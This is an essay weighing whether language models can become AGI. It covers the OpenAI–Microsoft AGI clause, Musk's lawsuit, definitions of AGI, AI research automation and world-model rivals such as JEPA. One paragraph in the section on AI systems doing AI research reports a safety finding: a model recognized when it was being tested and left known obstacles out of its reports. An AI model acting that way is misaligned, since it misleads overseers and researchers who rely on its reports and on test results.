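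A lab can also be far from AGI even if it needs no new ideas, because building enough data centers could take longer than having a good idea. In 2023, Altman described a long road to AGI and spoke only of compute.

### The AGI clause

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that required someone to decide when OpenAI's products had become AGI. OpenAI's website set out the original terms, which VentureBeat reported in 2023. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had "attained AGI". An AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", so Microsoft could sell products based on GPT models but would have no rights to an AGI.

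The contract thus treated OpenAI's products as not yet AGI until the board declared otherwise. Both companies evidently thought OpenAI's technology might one day become AGI, or they wouldn't have needed the clause. But the published terms covered whatever OpenAI built and didn't mention language models, so they don't show that either company expected AGI to be one.

A board can't easily apply a phrase like "most economically valuable work", and in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete test. According to documents that The Information described and Willison discusses, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a poor test of general intelligence, because a very popular but narrow product could pass it and a human-level system that OpenAI gave away might fail.

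The clause also gave OpenAI reasons to declare AGI too early and reasons to declare it too late. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might be able to use its sole power to declare AGI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Musk, by contrast, had alleged in 2024 that Altman and Microsoft handpicked a new board after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, and that this board had "every reason to delay" a declaration so that Microsoft could keep its license. Outsiders would have had to guess which incentive was stronger before they could learn anything from what the board declared.

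OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement on October 28, 2025. As OpenAI (2025) described the new terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and now included models built after AGI. Its revenue share would end when the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The negotiators apparently regarded compute as a usable measure of progress toward AGI, which hints at how they expected it to be built.

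Six months later the clause seems to have disappeared. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive license through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. As far as the published terms show, neither company now gains or loses contractual rights if OpenAI declares it has built AGI.

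### GPT-4 in court

Musk made the strongest version of the inference in his lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI had set out to build AGI and that GPT-4 already was AGI. He had a legal reason to claim this, because if GPT-4 was AGI, it fell outside Microsoft's license, and OpenAI had given a private company what it had promised to humanity. The first complaint, filed in February 2024, asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", as Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reported.

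His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and it got 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

Exam results and researchers' descriptions are both weak evidence that current models are AGI. The Charter's standard is doing paid work, and the bar exam tests only a small part of what a lawyer does. The Microsoft researchers conceded the point in dispute by including the word "incomplete" in their description. Researchers at DeepMind similarly classed ChatGPT and other leading LLMs as "Emerging" AGI, but this was Level 1 on a scale that ran to Level 5.

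Musk repeated and widened the request in a federal complaint in August 2024, asking the court to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other "next generation large language models" were AGI, according to the text in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. The case then centered on other questions. In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claim that emails between the founders formed an express contract but allowed a claim of implied contract to continue, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) reported.

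The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI ended on May 18, 2026, and the jury never had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. After three weeks of testimony, jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not rule on the merits. The two claims they considered were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. An appeal about the filing deadline wouldn't require a court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI either.

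## What it would mean for a current model to become AGI

By the time the jury rejected Musk's claims in 2026, OpenAI had released several generations of models newer than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Training a new model from scratch doesn't change the old one's weights, so the original GPT-4 was no closer to AGI than on the day it came out. People who expect a current model to become AGI almost certainly mean something other than its existing weights improving by themselves. They could mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

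### Four things that people call "the model"

"GPT" or "Claude" can refer to a checkpoint, a product name, an architecture or a research program.

A checkpoint can't develop, because its weights are fixed. Its performance can still change when someone improves the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. People can also discover abilities it had all along. Greg Brockman allowed for this at Astra's launch when he predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, as Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. If they date it to Astra, the model will have been AGI since its release, and only people's opinion of it will have changed.

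Product names identify models much less precisely. OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for a system of several models, including gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Two names can also refer to one model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5-Pro was the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more compute. A name can also pass to a model with a different role. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, above Terra and Luna, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*. In the GPT-6.2 generation, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, Astra is the flagship and Sol is the cheaper model for everyday work, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

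Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI kept the GPT name and the general recipe of training a model to predict text and then training it further. It almost certainly replaced the weights, because updating a model from 2023 would not require a training run as large as the one that produced GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that this run was the company's largest up to then and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). The model's training data ran to April 30, 2026, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

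The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify. They were released only eleven weeks apart, which would fit further training of the same weights. The newer model's price per token is 20% lower, which could mean that it is a smaller network trained from scratch, or just that OpenAI cut the price. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. So a version can be dropped from the product line while the name continues, and its weights could still be used in a later release without customers knowing.

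Someone can say that an architecture will lead to AGI without saying that any particular product will become it. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". He would be right if Anthropic or a Chinese lab built the first AGI from a text model, even though no OpenAI product would have become AGI. His remark supports the possibility claim and, on a natural reading, the path claim, but not the becoming claim.

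A research program is the loosest of the four. It consists of people, a goal, methods and lessons from earlier failures, and it can continue even after its members replace everything they have built.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs are an example of this. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. It used a tree search to combine two neural networks, one that suggested moves and one that judged positions. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, saw no human games and used a single network for both jobs. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind then extended nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

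DeepMind kept the research program and the combination of a neural network with a tree search throughout, but it did not keep the weights or the human games that AlphaGo had started from. "AlphaZero" names a method more than a model, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

Suppose someone had predicted in 2016 that AlphaGo would become a program that also played world-class chess. They would have been right about DeepMind's research, which led to AlphaZero, but wrong about the network that beat Lee Sedol, which never learned chess. If they had also assumed that the later program would depend on human games because AlphaGo did, they would have been wrong about the most important part of its design, since AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Forecasts that AGI will depend on human text because current LLMs do could be wrong in the same way.

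### Four relations between a present model and a later AGI

If a lab builds AGI in 2032, a model from 2026 could have contributed to it in any of four ways.

The lab may have continued training the 2026 weights, and only in this case would the 2026 model literally have become AGI. Post-training already works this way, turning a base model into an assistant by adjusting the weights that pretraining produced. A training log would confirm the relation if it showed that training started from the old checkpoint. Without a log, anyone who had both sets of weights could compare them. Two networks that start from different random numbers end up with their internal units in unrelated orders, so weights at the same position in each are almost uncorrelated. A network that has only had further training mostly keeps its order, and its weights usually remain correlated with the old ones. This correlation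 would fade after very long training or if the lab had rebuilt the network at a larger size.

Today's model is more likely to be succeeded by a new, similar model if the lab has much more compute in 2032, because the lab will probably want a bigger network. Historians would look for a training run that began from random weights and used a design and training method that an engineer from 2026 would recognize. Today's model would then have become AGI only in the sense that the first iPhone became the current one, through a series of new phones. The case is less clear if a lab trains a new network on the outputs of an old one, which passes on knowledge but not weights. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios, so Astra's predecessors shaped it in a way that a comparison of weights might miss.

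The 2026 model might instead remain as a component of the AGI, with other software doing things it can't. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, is working toward such a design. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a net that always has small holes, however densely one weaves it, and that truly new ideas require joining the LLM to a "symbolic procedure", meaning explicit concepts and rules that a program can revise. Historians could check whether the LLM was an important component by swapping in a much weaker one, as in the experiment described earlier.

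They should also run the opposite experiment and remove everything except the LLM. Unreasonable Labs reported that its platform suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. When a Transformer journalist and her editor each gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that they thought looked passable. Neither was an engineer, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that the LLM alone may have been enough for that example.

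Finally, the lab may have used the model as a tool to build an AGI with a different design and entirely new weights. Historians would look for a record showing that the LLM proposed the decisive idea or did much of the testing, and they would check that the finished system ran without any LLM inside. They would also have to estimate how much longer people would have taken without it, because an LLM that saved thirty years would be close to being the inventor, while one that saved a month would have been a convenience.

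A single model can have several of these relations to AGI at once. For instance, it could write code for its successor and grade the successor's answers during training. But not all of them mean that the model becomes AGI. It does if further training turns it into AGI, or if its successor is AGI and one treats models with the same product name as the same model. If the model is a component of AGI, whether it has become AGI is a matter of degree. A model used only as a tool to build AGI doesn't become it, just as OpenAI's engineers didn't become GPT-4 by designing it.

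### The view that AGI has already arrived

If a current model is already AGI, it needs no further development to become AGI. The possibility claim is then true, the first AGI was an LLM, and the only open question is how much better later systems will be.

Brockman takes this view. When a journalist asked him whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there". At the same briefing, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also calls Astra AGI, and had claimed in March that AGI was here. He isn't a neutral judge, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more reserved and wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's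 Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

If GPT-6 Astra's test results make it AGI, other models with similar results are AGI too. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on a broad index of benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24, Mynavi News reported. By that reasoning, OpenAI's everyday model was AGI within eleven weeks, and so were several of its competitors' models. This isn't absurd, but "AGI" would then describe a price tier more than a historic event.

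Four faculty members at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case in *Nature* in early 2026. According to *Are Current Large Language Models Already AGI?*, they distinguished three levels of general intelligence: passing a Turing test, expert performance, and superhuman performance. They argued that leading LLMs had reached the first two and that this was enough to count as general intelligence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They also argued that general intelligence doesn't require flawless performance, mastery of everything, a body, autonomy, or a human-like architecture, and that occasional hallucinations (confident false statements) don't disqualify a system. No human is flawless or has mastered everything, so at least that part of the argument seems right to most people who consider it.

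ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, declined to call Astra AGI, even though the foundation's president described it as the best model they had tested and a "meaningful step change". Live Science reported the foundation's reason: its puzzles are closed and deterministic, so a system can master them without being able to cope with the open-ended world. This limits what the benchmark can show, but Astra might still be AGI on other grounds.

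*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Brockman's and tries to make the term measurable. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from over a century of test results. The paper divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, adapts human tests to them, and counts only a score of 100% as AGI.

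| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The GPT line gained 30 points in about two and a half years, most of them in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained none in storing new memories, as one would expect from models whose weights don't change in use. Even if OpenAI perfected everything else, the score would stop at 90%. The 57% is the score of a product rather than a single checkpoint, because the team tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which software chooses between models. That score dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models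 since, so it is out of date as a measure of how close OpenAI's models are to AGI.

### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether the two sides expect a different result from any test. If they don't, they disagree only about the word.

More data about GPT-5 wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the *Nature* essay and Hendrycks's team, because they differ on what AGI requires. For Hendrycks and his co-authors, a single missing ability rules out AGI, while the *Nature* essay doesn't require mastery of everything. Both could accept that GPT-5 writes like an expert but retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software supplies the information, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI.

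A better experiment can't decide how to weight the ten domains either. Without memory storage in the list, GPT-5 would have scored 57 out of 90, or 63%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI against a set of criteria, says this one draws on a well-tested psychological theory but notes that adapting and weighting the tests for AI are separate choices that must be disclosed. It also points out that the definition doesn't state whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, requires "highly autonomous" systems. The same chatbot could therefore be AGI under one definition and not the other, even if everyone agreed on what it can do.

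Whether a notes file counts as memory depends partly on how we define memory and partly on how well the notes work. A model might pass a simple test of remembering a user's preferences if the harness feeds its notes back to it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure underlying abilities and avoid tasks that a system can solve with workarounds, so this probably wouldn't impress them. But people can test whether notes work as well as human memory over months of real work. If the notes did, the distinction between notes and memory would matter much less in practice.

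ARC Prize doubts whether skill in closed puzzles carries over to messy situations. This is a factual question, and a long trial in unfamiliar jobs would provide evidence either way. Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition is also a factual question, once someone has decided how to count "most" work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, the company's updated internal test of professional work. That result compares two models, but the Charter's definition calls for a comparison with people, over a wide range of occupations and with as little human supervision as a real employee would get.

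Brockman's own position is the hardest to test, because he didn't attach a definition to it. No failure of Astra's would clearly refute him.

### How an LLM could invent something unlike itself

A person who thinks that LLMs will never be AGI can still expect them to bring it about. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organization Convergent Research, made this argument to the publication Transformer, using the example of continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. Scaling need not solve that problem directly, he argued, since an LLM "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher".

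The argument works because designing a system doesn't require having its abilities. Aircraft engineers design planes without being able to fly themselves, and an LLM with frozen weights could write down a learning algorithm that updates weights safely. It also doesn't need to invent reliably, as long as someone can test its proposals. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 would work, and each test costs $10,000. Testing 20,000 independent proposals would give about an 86% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, and would cost $200 million, which large AI companies could easily afford.

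These invented numbers make the problem look easier than it is. A $10,000 test can involve only a small network, and many ideas that help small networks fail in large ones. The attempts also aren't independent, because they all come from models with much the same training. If there is a 50% chance that this training steers every proposal away from the right kind of idea, the chance of success falls to about 43%, and extra attempts can't raise it above 50%.

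Marblestone, for example, doesn't expect LLMs to invent such a method soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for them to "go outside" the current paradigm. Cao's net with holes implies the stronger claim that an LLM alone will never have a truly new idea, however long it runs.

Whether an LLM could find the missing idea depends largely on how new that idea has to be. The transformer recombined existing ideas. Researchers had been using attention with recurrent networks for translation since 2014, and "Attention Is All You Need" showed in 2017 that the recurrent network could be removed. If continual learning needs a step of that size, an LLM that keeps recombining published ideas might well find it. If it requires abandoning gradient descent or human text, the LLM will have far fewer relevant papers to draw on.

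Results in mathematics count somewhat against the strong version of Cao's view. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. In November 2026 Mowshowitz mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, produced with Claude's help and written for the proof checker Lean. He had not yet examined it. A confirmed proof would make it very hard to argue that LLMs can only repeat what they have read. But a program can check every step of such a proof, whereas researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a new learning algorithm works.

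### AI systems doing AI research

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI says none of the GPT-5.6 models reached that rating. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant roughly that the model helped each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would as an assistant.

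The tests behind the rating, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, measure work within the current approach. The model had to find out why real experiments at OpenAI had failed, write faster low-level code for a chip, and cut the time needed to train a small LLM to a given accuracy. It also had to improve an existing language model within a fixed budget and train models on data from machine-learning competitions. Mowshowitz was struck by a huge jump on the test of training speed. All of this work would help a lab build the next LLM sooner, so the results are good evidence for the modest form of the tool relation. The tests don't measure whether the model could invent a design that its creators hadn't thought of, because every task supplied the goal and a way to score it.

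Two other findings from the same safety assessment make the scores harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when OpenAI was testing it, so it may behave differently in tests than in real use. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a serious fault in research, because an unreported problem in an experiment can mislead everyone who builds on the results.

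Even a model that does much of a lab's research may speed it up less than expected. If an AI system did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would take 75% as long, making it about 1.33 times as fast. If the system did 90% of the work, the research would be ten times as fast.

Faster research also doesn't guarantee acceleration, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose every generation of models takes twice as much research as the one before, but also makes research 1.5 times as fast. The gap between generations then grows by a third each time, so AI reduces the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. If every generation instead made research three times as fast, each gap would be two-thirds of the previous one. Gaps of 12, 8 and then about 5 months would keep shrinking, and infinitely many generations would fit into three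 years. Real progress would hit some other limit first, such as the supply of chips or the time a training run takes. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra don't show which case we are in, because they measure how well the model does a set task, not how much harder the next improvement will be to find.

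## Whether AGI has to be built from a language model

The necessity claim is the boldest of the five because it rules out even designs that nobody has thought of yet. If it is true, the billions of dollars invested in other kinds of AI will never produce AGI. It is also the easiest to argue against, since humans have general intelligence and aren't LLMs.

### The argument from the brain

People have general intelligence, and a human brain isn't an LLM. So general intelligence doesn't require an LLM.

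Few people would dispute that humans are generally intelligent, since most definitions of AGI use human ability as the yardstick. The human brain may also learn by prediction, as an LLM does. As *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) recounts, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality, and later theorists argued that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. But a brain mostly predicts sights, sounds and the effects of its own movements, and children can walk and recognize faces long before they can read.

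*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists more differences between the brain and deep neural networks (those with many layers). The brain adjusts its connections locally, while a deep network relies on global updates. The brain also learns from far fewer labeled examples, keeps its skills for decades, and runs 85 billion neurons on about as much power as an electric shaver. Hooker concluded only that deep networks "may not be the only way". Her doubt is broader than the argument here requires, because an AGI could be a deep network without being an LLM.

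A better objection is that modern human intelligence depends on text. Nobody becomes a physicist without reading, so a machine that matches physicists may need text too. That is probably true, but people learn from far less text than LLMs do. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 550 million words in fifty years. By LeCun's figures, an LLM trains on at least 10 trillion tokens, over 10,000 times as much. The people who wrote the first books had none to learn from. An AGI might therefore need text without having to be a model that learned to think by predicting it.

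### From possible to buildable

The brain shows that general intelligence can exist without an LLM, but the claim that AGI must be built from one is about what people can build. Nuclear fusion powers the Sun, for example, but no commercial power station uses it. Hooker gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough. His idea was sound, but engineers didn't have the technology to build such machines until around the Second World War.

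AGI must be built from an LLM only if no other approach would ever work. Researchers would have to fail to work out how the brain learns, and fail to copy a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. Copying a human brain is a remote prospect. The adult fruit fly brain whose complete wiring diagram scientists published in 2024 has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many. Learning from video, from trial and error or from formal rules would have to hit limits that no amount of money could overcome. And if an LLM did become AGI, it would have to be unable to design a different kind of AGI, despite matching human researchers.

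The best argument that AGI has to be built from a language model is that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, people can't repeat that search, and text is the only shortcut because it records what human minds have worked out. But evolution relied on random variation and selected for survival and reproduction, so engineers looking for intelligence may need a much smaller search. The human genome also holds less than 800 megabytes of information, most of which isn't about the brain, so the instructions for growing a brain that can learn are fairly short. They could still be very hard to find, but it would be surprising if finding them were impossible.

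The weaker claim that nobody will build AGI any other way in the next twenty years may well be right, but it is a prediction about timing, which is the subject of the path claim.

### Why LLMs have a head start

People have already written down a large share of what they know, and a developer can copy a chemistry textbook at almost no cost, whereas filming the experiments behind it would be very expensive. Text is also compact. "The vase fell off the shelf and broke" describes in a few tokens what a video needs millions of pixels to show. Companies have to pay for data on everyday physical tasks, and Transformer reports that some pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

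LLMs also suit the available computers. Hooker calls this kind of advantage the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Deep networks started to work well after researchers began running them on graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

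The lottery can also hurt new ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but much worse on chips optimized for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that generative AI companies might likewise keep investing in transformers because they suit the chips, and neglect something better.

Hooker's history is a good reason to believe the path claim, but not the necessity claim. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, meaning that people wrote down facts and logical rules for a program to apply. The field's favorite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logic well but made neural networks awkward to write. An observer in 1980 could have concluded from the tools, funding and experienced researchers that AI had to be symbolic. Most researchers did keep working on symbolic AI for the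 next few years, but the observer would have been wrong that no other approach could work.

LLMs' hardware advantage is also smaller than it looks, because today's chips suit transformers and matrix multiplication in general, and several rivals to LLMs also use transformers. Hooker estimated that a new chip took $30 million to $80 million and two or three years to develop. A start-up with a billion dollars could now afford one even at several times that price. Chip companies may also adapt on their own. AMD has agreed to buy World Labs, a start-up that builds models of three-dimensional environments. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, mainly wants to learn what hardware future AI models will need, according to KultureGeek's *AMD rachète World Labs pour 8,2 milliards de dollars et contrer Nvidia*.

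The funding gap is harder to close. In 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy $250 billion of cloud services, over 200 times what LeCun's AMI Labs raised in its first big round. Rivals also lack LLM developers' years of practice in running huge training jobs.

We can see what these advantages support by splitting up the path claim. If AGI arrives at all, then:

P(the first AGI is an LLM) = P(an LLM can be AGI) × P(an LLM gets there first, if it can)

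Cheap text, suitable chips and a head start mostly raise the last term. With illustrative values of 60% and 90%, the path claim has a probability of 54%. Raising the 90% to 100% would increase that only to 60%, because a head start doesn't help if language models can't lead to AGI. These advantages also don't affect whether another design could reach AGI twenty years later. If one could, the necessity claim would be false.

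### Predicting meanings instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model turns what it observes into an encoding, a set of vectors that summarizes the scene, and predicts the encoding of whatever is missing or comes next. To predict what happens to a vase falling off a shelf, a video generator has to draw every shard, while a JEPA model only has to predict an encoding, which can record that the vase broke and leave out where each shard landed.

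Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and an encoder E turned the visible parts into vectors. A second network, the predictor P, then had to guess the vectors for the hidden parts:

loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the whole clip, and Δ marks the hidden positions. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the loss adds up the absolute differences. If the encoder gave every video the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the team took the targets from a second encoder, Ē. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, and gradient descent doesn't adjust them directly.

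This model can make predictions, but not about the effects of a robot's movements. So the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. Given the current scene and a possible movement, the predictor estimates the encoding of the next frame.

A person gives the arm a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements and predicts the result of each. It keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the encoding of the goal picture, samples new movements around those, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. In effect, the software picks the action a that minimizes ‖P(a; current state) − E(goal picture)‖₁.

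Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two labs that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, which they fine-tuned on the same robot dataset. Each system got ten attempts per task in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
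| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and failed every time it tried to pick up and place an object. These results support LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful for planning, although both systems had the same 20% success rate at grasping a box.

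These are impressive results for 62 hours of robot data, but people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team gave the robot three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures in *RoboJEPA*. Their largest model has an 8-billion-parameter predictor and was trained on data from 12 kinds of robots. Given only a picture of the final state, it succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. The model π0.5, which takes its instructions in words, succeeded at 5%, 0% and 53% respectively. Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the systems differed in training and in how they received their goals, and they suspect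 that π0.5 did badly at lifting partly because "lift" is a rare instruction in its data. Still, their model's lower success rate at pick-and-place suggests that planning several steps ahead remains the hard part.

Their scaling results are more encouraging, but they also show the main obstacle. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models well, so JEPA models seem to improve predictably with compute, as LLMs do. But the curve also implies that the largest models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and training method. Training on longer predictions lowered that minimum somewhat. More data might lower it further, but the 23 public datasets they used contain only 6,692 hours of recordings with matching actions, or about nine months' worth.

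LeCun would say that data is a strength of his approach. At a conference in Paris, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Video is plentiful, but a planner needs to learn about causes, and video paired with a record of what someone did to cause the events in it is scarce.

JEPA has conceptual problems too. The predictor in these systems gives a single answer, so if a vase could fall to the left or the right, the predictor may blend the two outcomes. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a version that predicts a range of possible futures, but researchers have checked it only in theory and on toy problems. In the article that 蒋 adapted, Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information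 a model keeps is useful.

Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, doubts that a model should compress reality so heavily. Dreamer 4 learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practiced inside that model until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. Hafner thinks a system that can represent how the world works is already very close to AGI. But Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says that people also reason about causes and about other people's thoughts, and he doubts that making world models bigger will produce those abilities.

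Investors have been less hesitant. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in a round co-led by Jeff Bezos's investment firm, but LeCun has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMD is paying $8.2 billion in shares for World Labs, which has about 70 employees. World Labs' main product, Marble, generates 3D scenes from descriptions and isn't a JEPA system. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reported that Emulate, a start-up founded by former DeepMind researchers, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million. This funding isn't evidence that the approach will reach AGI, and nobody has shown that a model trained mainly on video can do a lawyer's or a mathematician's work.

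### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different route in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that imitating people can take AI only so far, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. They expect future systems to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with success judged by measurable effects on the world instead of human approval.

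AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, is the main precedent. As it played against itself, its network learned to predict which moves its tree search ranked highest and how the games ended. After about 44 million games, it beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs.

This method suits chess unusually well because a computer can simulate a game perfectly in a fraction of a second, and the rules determine who won. But no one can run a hospital 44 million times to learn from the results. Driving falls in between. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has covered over 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, far more than any human driver covers.

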